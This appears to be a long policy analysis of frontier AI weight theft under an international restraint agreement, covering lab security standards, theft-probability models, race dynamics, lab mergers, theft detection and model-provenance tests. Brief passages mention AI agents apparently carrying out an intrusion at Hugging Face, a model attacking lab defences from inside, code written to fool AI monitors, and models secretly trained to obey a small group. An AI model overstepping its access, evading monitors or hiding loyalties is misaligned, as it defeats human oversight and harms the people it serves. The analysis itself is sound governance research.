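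Anthropic's record in 2026 casts some doubt on the more recent estimate. In March the company revealed the existence of Mythos Preview too early through a badly configured website system, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic opened the model to selected customers. Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights, which is different from using the model. But these are basic mistakes, and RAND expects a company at SL3 to hold its suppliers to its own security standard.

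Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He takes this as a sign that current security is far from able to stop one.

### A standard for the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, began work in March 2025 to make it possible. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to let laboratories reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them all to adopt it immediately. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

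The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. For each control it covers, it reprints the official text and adds what a laboratory would have to do differently, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The web edition lists 43 controls in 10 families, covering areas such as access, staff, buildings and suppliers. These are only part of what SL5 would need, because the first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

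Under the draft, a laboratory would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. All code would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run in an enclave. A physical limit on data transfer over the enclave's connection would prevent anyone from copying the weights out that way, even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would require encrypted storage devices. Nobody could enter the protected areas alone, and the rooms would be shielded against electronic eavesdropping and normally have no windows.

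Laboratories can't add much of this protection later. The shielding has to be part of the building's construction. Chips need security features that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and the threat models for commercial chips leave out physical attacks. Manufacturers must include the security features before they finish a chip's design, so a laboratory that wants suitable chips in 2029 has to persuade a manufacturer years earlier.

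This makes Dean's 12 months look optimistic. He assumed that highly capable AI would help, but the work would still have to wait for new chips and buildings. The strongest protection may also arrive after the models that most need it, because the draft's main use is to protect a laboratory that is close to automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to do that by 2028.

### What it would cost, and who would pay

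High security slows research. In her talk Thiergart said that dividing information as strictly as secret American programmes usually do would reduce AI companies' productivity far too much. Government security clearances take too long, many key researchers aren't American citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote site. The limit on data leaving an enclave may also rule out the usual way of spreading one training run over several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might continue if staff carried updates between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative.

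A company that accepts these drawbacks when its rivals don't risks falling behind them. It would also bear only part of the harm from a theft, as Nevo points out, so it has less reason to prevent one than society does. A restraint agreement would reduce both problems. If every company has to meet the same standard, none falls behind by meeting it, and parties that want slower AI research have less reason to mind the delay.

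There are also practical reasons to involve governments. A private employer can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks could ever be good enough for SL5. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from a leading state's top-priority operation. He proposes that the US government first build small prototypes that only run models, and then full data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with companies.

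RAND, Dean's workshop polls and the task force all suggest that the laboratories need government help. Their contributors overlap (Nevo also co-wrote the RAND study), and some would probably work on a government programme to provide it. Still, it is hard to see how a company could stop a state's spies without another state's help.

### How AI changes the contest

RAND's experts rated the attackers of 2024, most of whom had to rely on human hackers. AI can now supply some of those hackers' skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The forum also reports that a version of GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by AISI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI's abilities on such tests now double at least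 every four months, compared with every eight months before.

In AISI's earlier tests, an attempt on a simulated, undefended company network cost about $85. At that price, an attacker in RAND's lowest class, with $1,000 to spend, could afford 11 attempts. A frontier laboratory is a far harder target. But if AI lets a criminal group do work that used to take an intelligence agency, the defences that RAND listed for SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers they were meant for. AI helps attackers less with some other ways of stealing weights, such as getting a bribed employee past a guard.

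Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development and have AI search the records for signs of spying. Dean expects that once AI does most of the research, laboratories could cut the number of people who know their latest secrets from about 2,000 to about 100. But Nevo thinks attackers may adopt new tools faster, because a company has to evaluate and approve a defensive tool before installing it everywhere. Some defensive tools also create new weaknesses. For example, an attacker could write code meant to fool the AI system that checks it, and Thiergart and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably detect such tricks by a sophisticated opponent.

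After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's own agents probably carried out, laboratories also have to consider that a model might attack their defences from the inside, where it may already have access to important systems. Many of the precautions against spies would also restrain a model, but the first draft of the SL5 standard has none designed specifically for this threat.

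### Can a model in daily use be safe from a state?

RAND doubts that any system connected to the internet can currently withstand a determined and capable state, at least with standard products and methods, and a model that serves the public has to be connected. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a company could keep running models at all under SL5, and the network described in the 2026 draft is for development, training and internal use. So for the next few years, a laboratory may have to choose between selling access to a model and giving it the strongest protection.

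Even isolated networks can be breached. RAND's list of attack routes includes ways into them, and its examples of well-protected victims include Iran's nuclear programme and several American intelligence agencies. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. A state willing to spend years and $1 billion may still succeed.

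Good security could still force a state to spend that much and give a single theft the highest priority, which few states could do often. To find out how close the laboratories are to that level of security, Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies attack them four times a year, using a foreign state's methods, and require them to quickly fix whatever the attacks reveal.

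## How does laboratory security change the number of frontier actors?

A thief who wants a frontier model can take it from any laboratory that has one. The parties to an agreement therefore need to worry about the chance that someone steals weights from at least one laboratory, which depends on how many laboratories have frontier models and how well each guards its weights.

### The chance of at least one theft

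Suppose that laboratory i loses its weights at a steady rate of λi a year, and that thefts from different laboratories are independent. Its chance of getting through T years without a theft is exp(−T·λi). Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that no laboratory loses anything, so the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − exp(−T·Σλi)

Here Σλi is the sum of all the laboratories' rates. Nobody has measured these rates, and the values in the table are illustrative. Five laboratories is a realistic number, since Khanna wrote to five American companies about weight theft.

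| Laboratories and their yearly rates | Sum of the rates | Chance of at least one theft in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five at 5% | 25% | 71% |
| One at 5% | 5% | 22% |
| Five at 0.5% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Four at 0.5% and one at 5% | 7% | 30% |
| One at 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |

The least secure laboratory with a frontier model accounts for most of the risk of theft. If all five laboratories cut their theft rates tenfold, the chance of a theft falls from 71% to 12%. If only four do, it falls to 30%. Making those four theft-proof would then reduce the chance only to 22%, whereas bringing the fifth up to their standard would reduce it to 12%.

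Laboratories seem to differ a good deal in security, as Thiergart's estimate suggested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, while others have made no public commitments on security. At the extreme, some companies publish their weights.

Poor security at a laboratory matters less if its models are well behind the frontier. But a halt might stop the leaders and let the others catch up, and after a year or two that laboratory's weights would be as valuable as anyone's. The parties would need to tighten its security before it caught up.

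### Where the assumptions fail

Thefts from different laboratories aren't independent, because the laboratories share suppliers and rent from some of the same cloud companies, and intruders can get in through them, as they did at Fireworks AI. If a shared supplier exposes every laboratory's weights at a rate of 2% a year, adding that rate to the laboratories' own rates raises the chance of a theft from five careful laboratories from 12% to 20%. None of the five could prevent a theft through the supplier by improving its own network.

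The formula also adds up the rates as if every laboratory had its own attackers. A state that can mount only a few top-priority operations may direct them all at the easiest target. In the extreme case, only the weakest laboratory's rate counts. The risk is then 22% for one laboratory at 5%, for five laboratories at 5%, and for four careful laboratories with one careless one. The true risk is probably between this extreme and the formula's result, since several states and gangs may be trying at once. If the careless laboratory improves, its attackers may turn to the others. A laboratory that seems to have a rate of 0.5% may have it only because attackers have an easier target elsewhere.

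Theft rates are also likely to rise as models become more valuable. Dean guessed that the share of compromised employees at the leading American laboratory would double to 1% in 2026 as governments paid more attention to AI. If each of the five careful laboratories starts at a rate of 0.5% a year and that rate doubles every year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 54%, compared with 12% if the rate stays constant. Security that was good enough when the parties signed an agreement may therefore be inadequate a few years later, even if nobody has relaxed it.

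After the first theft there is one more copy to steal, and the thief may guard it badly. Dean expected Chinese companies to invest little in security before 2026, partly because publishing their models left them little to protect. In his scenario, though, a state-run Chinese project later reaches the highest security level before the Americans do. If a thief loses its copy to other thieves at a rate of 20% a year, that is eight times the combined rate for the five careful laboratories, and the chance of an onward theft within three years is 45%. The thief might also sell the model, as Khan sold his centrifuges, and the laboratories can do nothing to prevent either the sale or the onward theft.

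### From thefts to actors

A theft creates an effective frontier actor only if the weights reach someone with enough chips and skill. If a fraction q of thefts do this, the chance of at least one new effective actor is 1 − exp(−q·T·Σλi). With q at one half, the chance falls from 71% to 46% for five careless laboratories and from 12% to 6% for five careful ones.

The value of q depends on who is stealing. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, leaving about 5% for everyone else. It concludes that mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers to developing frontier AI independently. Stealing a model would spare them the cost of training it, but they would still be short of chips. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes a similar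 point about the open-weight model Kimi K3. Its developer recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so many people who can download the model are still far from being able to use it. A government could easily get 64 chips, but not always the thousands it would need to rival a laboratory.

China already has companies that train models at or near the frontier, so a Chinese theft would narrow the gap between two existing actors and might not add a new one. A theft by a middle power with large data centres and no frontier model would most clearly add one. If the United States and China both signed an agreement, those outside it would together have about a tenth of the world's computing capacity, on the 2025 figures, unless they built or rented more.

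### Other routes to the same capability

Even perfect security wouldn't keep the number of actors fixed, because outsiders can also distil a model or develop their own. Commey mainly examines whether a developer should publish or withhold a dangerous model, but his account of how outsiders acquire the capability also applies here. In that account, an outsider pursues theft, distillation and in-house development at the same time. The routes are independent, each has a constant rate of success, and the outsider acquires the capability as soon as one succeeds. The average wait is therefore one divided by the sum of the rates.

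Commey assumes a total rate of 0.95 a year for a sophisticated adversary, which makes the average wait 1.05 years. He doesn't say how much of that rate comes from each route, so the split in the first row below is invented. All the numbers in the second row are also invented.

| Situation | Theft | Distillation | Own development or a free download | Average wait | Average wait if theft is impossible |
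| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open race | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 12.6 months | 13.3 months |
| Halt, with the best models kept private | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 years | 20 years |

Preventing theft delays the outsider by about three weeks in the race and by ten years under the halt, although the rate of theft is the same in both. Better laboratory security does little to limit the number of frontier actors while other routes to the frontier are open, but it has a large effect once an agreement has closed most of those routes.

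The estimated delay under the halt is probably too long, because outsiders would try harder to get the capability. In Commey's model, an actor chooses how much effort to put into getting it, and more effort raises the actor's rate of success but costs more. His equation implies that an actor will make more effort if the capability is worth more to it or if it would otherwise wait longer. With his discount rate of 0.35 and the equation's other constants set to 1, an actor makes roughly twice the effort when its rate without any effort falls from 0.9 to 0.05 a year. An agreement that ends distillation and open-weight releases should therefore lead to more attempts at theft.

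A constant rate fits theft better than independent development, because a development team that has worked for three years is closer to success than one that has just started. Commey also leaves out common shocks, such as a breach at a supplier that exposes several laboratories, and outsiders who learn from one another. What counts as an adequate substitute also depends on the task.

He acknowledges that his numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute. His simulations are still useful for showing the direction of the effect. He compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 25.3% of cases when adversaries' acquisition rates were in the slowest quarter of his range, but in only 12.9% when they were in the fastest quarter. The exact shares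 depend heavily on the ranges he chose, but a developer clearly gains less from withholding a model that its adversaries will soon have anyway.

### Why more actors can mean more danger

If restraint breaks down, the number of actors affects how recklessly they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to its team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

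A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

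The calculation is easiest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ. It also loses ε/n, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by its chance of winning. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(e·n), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e·n), or zero if µ is at least e·n. Only the winner's precautions matter, and each team is less likely to win when there are more teams, so each has less reason to take precautions.

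Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if each knows everyone's. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
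| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but the middle row is an exception. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks. If skill also matters a great deal, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win, so the danger falls slightly.

More information usually raises the risk of disaster too. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety, s, equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% risk of disaster. If the second team steals something that halves the lead, and the leader knows it, the risk rises to 70%. So a Chinese theft that added no new actor could still make a race much more dangerous. The thief also learns from stolen weights how capable its victim is, which moves the race towards the bottom row of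 the table.

These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once, that they all dislike each other equally, and that their capabilities are independent. The last assumption fails as soon as one team steals from another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally. A gang that can run a stolen model but can't build the next one may be dangerous for other reasons, but it doesn't count as a team here because it adds nothing to the race to build more powerful AI.

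### Would merging the laboratories help?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge to reduce the number of teams. Others favour a single national project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, predicts that the leading laboratories will merge "voluntarily" (quotation marks in the original) and that the US government will be in charge.

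The theft formula gives some support for merging laboratories. Combining five laboratories, each with a theft rate of 5%, into one with the same rate reduces the five-year chance of a theft from 71% to 22%. But keeping all five separate and improving each to 0.5% reduces it further, to 12%. A merged project would also be a single big target, so it probably wouldn't keep the rate that its parts had. Merging five laboratories at 0.5% makes theft less likely only if the new project's rate stays below 2.5%, five times the rate of each original laboratory.

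Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation labels a rough note, gives reasons why merging Western projects into one could make theft either more or less likely. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money, and closer access to government protection. It would also provoke more serious attacks sooner, leaving it less time to prepare. A very large project might have more weak points than several small ones, since some weak points increase with the number of people and buildings. Forethought can't tell what the overall effect would be. It thinks merging would do more to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would be very capable and have more reason to try.

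The effect on racing is also uncertain. Merging American laboratories would combine their chips, which could give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down later. But China might respond by combining its own laboratories, and if the American government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find a pause harder to defend.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would face no Western competitor with the skill to expose its misconduct and no commercial pressure to sell its best models. A small group could use those models to seize control of the government. The group might also train the models to obey it secretly, and few independent experts would be able to find out. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging is "probably net bad" for this reason. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025),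 which makes a case for a national project, accepts that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways, and it proposes safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command. Lawfare adds that a secretive project would make the public lose trust in AI. It compares this with nuclear power, which has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but suffered from its association with weapons.

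Not everyone agrees that private companies are the safer choice. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". Five companies can also hold a great deal of power, though they can at least watch one another.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project does only pre-training and safety testing, and private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. This would spread power more widely, but any company that received the weights would be another place to steal them from. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively supports a project that several countries run together, with reservations about bureaucracy and, again, concentrated power. Such a project would give its members less reason to steal from each other, but it would have to give their governments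 or staff some access, and some of those governments might later leave.

Laboratories can get much of the security benefit of merging without doing so. Suppose four laboratories each have a 0.5% annual chance of theft and a fifth has a 5% chance. If the parties bar the fifth from holding frontier weights until it meets the others' standard, the five-year chance of a theft falls from 30% to 10%, and four separate companies remain to check one another. A government that could protect one merged project could probably help to protect four. The case for merging them into a single project depends on the claim that several laboratories cannot all reach the highest level of security, which no laboratory has yet reached.

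## Would a theft be noticed, and could it be proved?

The parties to an agreement can respond to a theft only if they find out about it. An investigator would want to know whether data left the developer's network, whether it included usable weights, who took it, and whether the thief is running the model. Each question needs different evidence, and the investigator might answer one with confidence and never answer the others.

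### Did data leave, and was it the weights?

A developer would first check its network logs, which show how much data went where, and its access logs, which show who opened which files. If a server that normally sends out short answers suddenly sent out a terabyte, somebody should notice. But a patient thief could avoid a sudden jump by spreading the terabyte over 90 days, at about 129 kilobytes a second. That would have added less than 2% to the text that DeepSeek's service was sending its users. A bribed employee who carried the file out on a drive wouldn't appear in the network logs, and an intruder with enough control could alter the access logs.

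The amount of data transferred doesn't show what the data was, especially if the thief encrypted it. Developers store a large model as many files, and the thief needs all of them, plus the decryption keys if the developer keeps the files encrypted. Records of who used the keys may be more informative than records of traffic. If the transfer left out some files, the thief may not have a working model, but the developer can't be sure that the thief didn't copy those files another way. Fireworks AI had to correct its first account of its breach, so even the victim may need time to work out what was stolen.

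State hackers have often stayed hidden for a long time. Russian intelligence officers were inside the network of SolarWinds, an American software company, by September 2019. They hid code in updates that went to thousands of its customers, including several US government departments. The breach became known only in December 2020, when the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own hacking tools. The United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

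A thief of weights has to move far more data than a spy who reads emails, which gives defenders a better chance of noticing. But the thief can leave once it has the file, and these examples include only intrusions that were eventually discovered. If a theft went unnoticed for 15 months, as the SolarWinds intrusion did, the stolen model would already be worse than models anyone could download for free in an open race, but would still be at the frontier under a halt.

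### Intelligence reports and insiders

Governments might learn of a theft by intercepting the thief's messages or recruiting someone who works with the stolen model. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a leading American company that pauses work on a dangerous model for at least a few months to develop safeguards. A foreign state then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build something more powerful. Before the theft, American intelligence had picked up signs that foreign states knew about the model and might be planning to steal it.

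Wasil and colleagues argue that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, but that detection is less useful by then because nobody can take the weights back. They would therefore focus on detecting the intention to steal. That makes sense for a government protecting one company, but a late discovery would still help the parties to an agreement, who would otherwise keep making decisions based on a false belief about who has a frontier model.

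### Who took it?

The September 2026 US advisory on distillation is an example of a public attribution. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the three issuing agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. Some requests went through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. The agencies were much more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of saying that the government had ordered them.

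Distillers have to query a model repeatedly, so their victims can collect a lot of evidence. A thief of weights may need to break in only once and could use similar intermediaries to hide. If three agencies with that much evidence were still unsure about the government's role, they would probably be less sure after a single break-in. That uncertainty matters for an agreement because a theft by a criminal gang and a theft by a signatory's intelligence service call for different responses.

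### Is anyone running it?

Running a model uses chips and electricity, which outsiders can sometimes observe. A machine with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so nobody would find it by its power use. The 14,000 H200s that might run 30,000 agents would draw about 18 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors could probably find a new building that drew that much power, but a country with a gigawatt-scale data centre could supply it from less than 2% of the centre's capacity.

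Power use also doesn't reveal which model is running. A data centre running stolen weights looks from outside much like one running Kimi K3. A sudden purchase of chips might still raise suspicion, especially in a country with no known use for them.

### Testing where a model came from

If a suspect model is available to the public, an investigator can compare its answers with those of the original model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test based on unusual mistakes, because correct answers are little help when any good model gives them. Zhang and colleagues took 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions and kept those where the original model tended to choose the same wrong option whatever order the options came in, and where an unrelated model usually didn't choose it. They put the 40 best questions to the suspect, each with the options in four different orders, and counted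 how many of its 160 answers matched the original's mistakes.

One test of whether two models are related was tried on 770 pairs, 98 of which were related. With the threshold set so that no more than 1% of unrelated pairs would count as a match, the test recognised 87.8% of the related ones. The best of four earlier methods recognised about 19%. The test also worked when the suspect model had different instructions or settings.

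But the models tested had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and no one had altered the tested models to evade the test, as a thief might. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew where the questions came from could train the suspect model to answer them differently, though an investigator could make this harder by keeping the questions secret. They also warn against accusing anyone on the basis of the test alone.

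*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data instead. Models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than examples from early on. If the developer shuffled its data at random, what an unrelated model memorized will have no connection to that order, so the developer can calculate exactly how likely such a model would be to match it as closely by chance. The paper tested more than 40 models adapted from two open families, and this probability was at most about one in 100 million for all but six.

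This method can work without access to the suspect model if the investigator has text the model generated. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but the developer has to repeat the last part of its training run, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in a different order. For a model like GPT-5, 1% would be about 6.6 × 10²³ operations on Epoch's estimate, two thirds of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a whole training run. Another version takes less computation but needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. To convince other governments, the developer would probably also have to show them some of its training data.

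An investigator who can get hold of the suspect's weights is in a much stronger position than one who can only test how the model behaves. As Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." An exact copy of the weights is easy to recognise, and a copy with a little further training will still have mostly similar numbers. For more heavily altered models, *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) mentions a method that gives both models the same inputs and compares the activity inside them.

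A developer can also prepare for a theft by training its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret passphrase. If a suspect model gave the same answer, the match would be hard to explain as a coincidence. But the thief might remove that answer through further training, deliberately or by accident, so its absence wouldn't show that the model wasn't stolen.

### Why distillation confuses the tests

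Similar answers don't prove that anyone stole the weights, because distillation produces them too. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that even two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative. Zhang and colleagues tested distilled models but counted them as relatives of the model whose weights they started from, so the results don't show how often a distilled model would look like a relative of its teacher.

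Researchers can sometimes identify the teacher. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well a suspect model and an earlier version of it predicted the answers of several possible teachers. The likely source was the teacher whose answers the suspect had improved most at predicting. The method was almost always right for 19 models that the researchers had distilled themselves, and it correctly picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for all seven published models known to have learned from it.

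But without R1's reasoning steps, the method's accuracy on those seven fell to zero. Developers usually hide these steps, so an outsider couldn't repeat the test properly on the leading closed models, although the companies could use their own records. The method was also less reliable at deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher. When the researchers removed the true teacher and set the threshold using other teachers, the test wrongly identified a substitute as the teacher in five of 19 cases.

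Several Chinese companies have allegedly distilled Claude and GPT models, so some resemblance to those models is to be expected. A company caught with a suspicious model could admit to distillation and deny the more serious theft. A thief could also use the stolen weights to train a model of its own and publish only that one. Comparing the published model's weights with the stolen ones would then show no match.

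None of these tests can be run if the thief keeps the model private. An intelligence agency that used stolen weights to sift intercepted messages would never need to let outsiders query the model. Text it published or unusually skilful cyberattacks it carried out might give it away, but free models and distillation would often explain those too.

### Missed thefts and false alarms

An unnoticed theft would leave the signatories holding back while a rival they didn't know about moved ahead. Suppose the thief improved the stolen model at half the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year. After 15 months, that model would be almost 9 points ahead of the signatories' models, a little more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

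Parties that look hard for thefts will sometimes find one that didn't happen. A test that is wrong about only 1% of innocent models can still produce mostly false alarms if stolen models are rare. The table applies the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured to three invented situations:

| Share of tested models that really derive from stolen weights | Chance that a match is correct |
| --- | --- |
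| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |

How certain the parties need to be of a theft depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let M be the harm from staying restrained after a real theft and F the harm from ending restraint when no theft had happened. If staying restrained and ending restraint were the only options, a party should end restraint only if the probability of a theft was above F/(F + M). When the two harms are equal, this threshold is 50%, so a match in the middle row would not be enough. If F is three times M, the threshold is 75%.

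The longer an agreement lasts, the more likely the parties are to make this mistake. If the chance of a false accusation is 5% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 40%. A good new model could be enough to prompt an accusation. For example, someone who already expected a theft could see Z.ai's rapid progress in building exploits as the result of one.

Companies have less to lose from false alarms than governments in an agreement do, because a government wrongly accused of stealing weights might leave the agreement. In their September advisory, the American agencies suggested that developers quietly give suspected distillers altered answers. The Next Web objects that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

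### Who would admit it, and who could prove it?

A developer whose weights have been stolen has reasons to keep quiet. It could lose customers and investors, and regulators might stop it from training new models until it improved its security. OpenAI didn't tell the public about the 2023 break-in at its staff forum. Wasil and colleagues recommend that officials regularly interview employees of AI companies, run a hotline for them and place auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors. These measures would make it harder for a company to hide a theft from its own government.

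They wouldn't force the government to tell the other signatories. A government might hide the theft to avoid embarrassment, or because it feared the others would leave the agreement. A government that wanted to leave anyway might exaggerate a minor breach. A duty to report thefts would help only if the other signatories had some chance of finding out when a government failed to report one.

An accuser may also be unable to show its best evidence. If a state learned of a theft by reading the thief's messages, publishing them would prompt the thief to change its codes and might put an informer in danger. The United States faced this problem after the wartime theft of atomic secrets. The decrypted Soviet messages that exposed Klaus Fuchs also pointed to Theodore Hall. Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the United States never charged him, largely because it would have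 had to reveal in court the messages, which it kept secret until 1995.

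## Could a single theft unravel mutual restraint?

After a theft, each signatory of a restraint agreement has to decide whether to resume frontier development. The thief may overtake a signatory that stays within the limits, but resuming adds to the dangers that led the parties to hold back, such as losing control of a very powerful AI.

### When a signatory should stay

Let q be the chance that a rival dangerously overtakes a signatory that stays restrained, and q′ the smaller chance if the signatory resumes. D is the signatory's loss if it is overtaken. Resuming raises the chance of a catastrophe by r, and C is the loss from a catastrophe.

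The expected loss is q·D from staying and q′·D + r·C from resuming. (Any risk of catastrophe that exists either way cancels out.) The signatory should therefore stay if:

(q − q′)·D < r·C

Suppose that D is half of C and that r is 5%. The table applies the condition to two invented thefts:

| Thief | q | q′ | (q − q′)·D | r·C | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has few chips | 10% | 4% | 0.03C | 0.05C | Stay |
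| Has large data centres | 30% | 15% | 0.075C | 0.05C | Resume |

With these values, a signatory should resume only if doing so cuts its chance of falling behind by more than 10 percentage points. The reduction may be smaller than that even when the thief is dangerous. If q were 60% and q′ were 55%, for example, the signatory would be in serious trouble but would still do better to stay.

The break-even point depends heavily on how the signatory judges the two losses and the added risk:

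| Added risk of catastrophe (r) | D is a quarter of C | D is half of C | D equals C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 30% | Never resume | 60 points | 30 points |

Two governments could agree on every fact about a theft and still reach opposite decisions. A government that sees falling behind as being as bad as a catastrophe would resume even if the thief had few chips, because resuming cuts its risk by 6 points and its break-even point is 5. A government that puts r at 10% and D at half of C would stay even if the thief had large data centres.

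Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the current course of AI development is very likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A government that shared their view would choose a value near the bottom of the table, where hardly any theft would justify leaving the agreement. But Qian's conversations in Washington suggest that many officials are more afraid of losing to China, which would put them towards the right of the table and perhaps near the top.

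A signatory may also be unsure whether a theft has happened. Suppose that resuming would cut its chance of falling behind by 3 points if there had been no theft, and by 15 points if a state with large data centres had the weights. With the break-even point at 10, it should resume only if it thinks the probability of a theft is above 58%. (This is the earlier threshold F/(F + M), with F at 0.035C and M at 0.025C.)

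### How one exit could lead to others

Each signatory's decision also depends on whether it expects the others to stay. After the theft by the thief with few chips, neither of two signatories would leave if each were certain that the other would stay, because resuming would cut its risk by only 6 points. But each signatory is a frontier developer with far more chips than the thief. If one resumed, the other might cut its risk by 18 points by resuming too, which is well over the break-even point.

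Staying is therefore the best choice if the other stays, and leaving is the best choice if the other leaves. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each signatory's decision depends on how likely it thinks the other is to leave:

- Before the theft, resuming would have cut its risk by 3 points if the other stayed. It could tolerate up to a 47% chance that the other would leave.
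- After the theft, that figure is 6 points, and it can tolerate only a 33% chance.

This assumes r stays at 5%, although the added risk could be higher or lower once another party is racing. The theft alone does not give either signatory enough reason to leave, but it reduces how much mistrust the agreement can survive.

A public theft threatens mutual restraint more than a secret one does. If only one signatory knows about the theft, it can assume that the other has no new reason to leave the agreement. Once the news is public, each has to consider that the other may be thinking about leaving and may suspect it of the same. A large chip purchase or a delayed inspection that would have worried nobody a month earlier might then convince one signatory that the chance of the other leaving is above a third.

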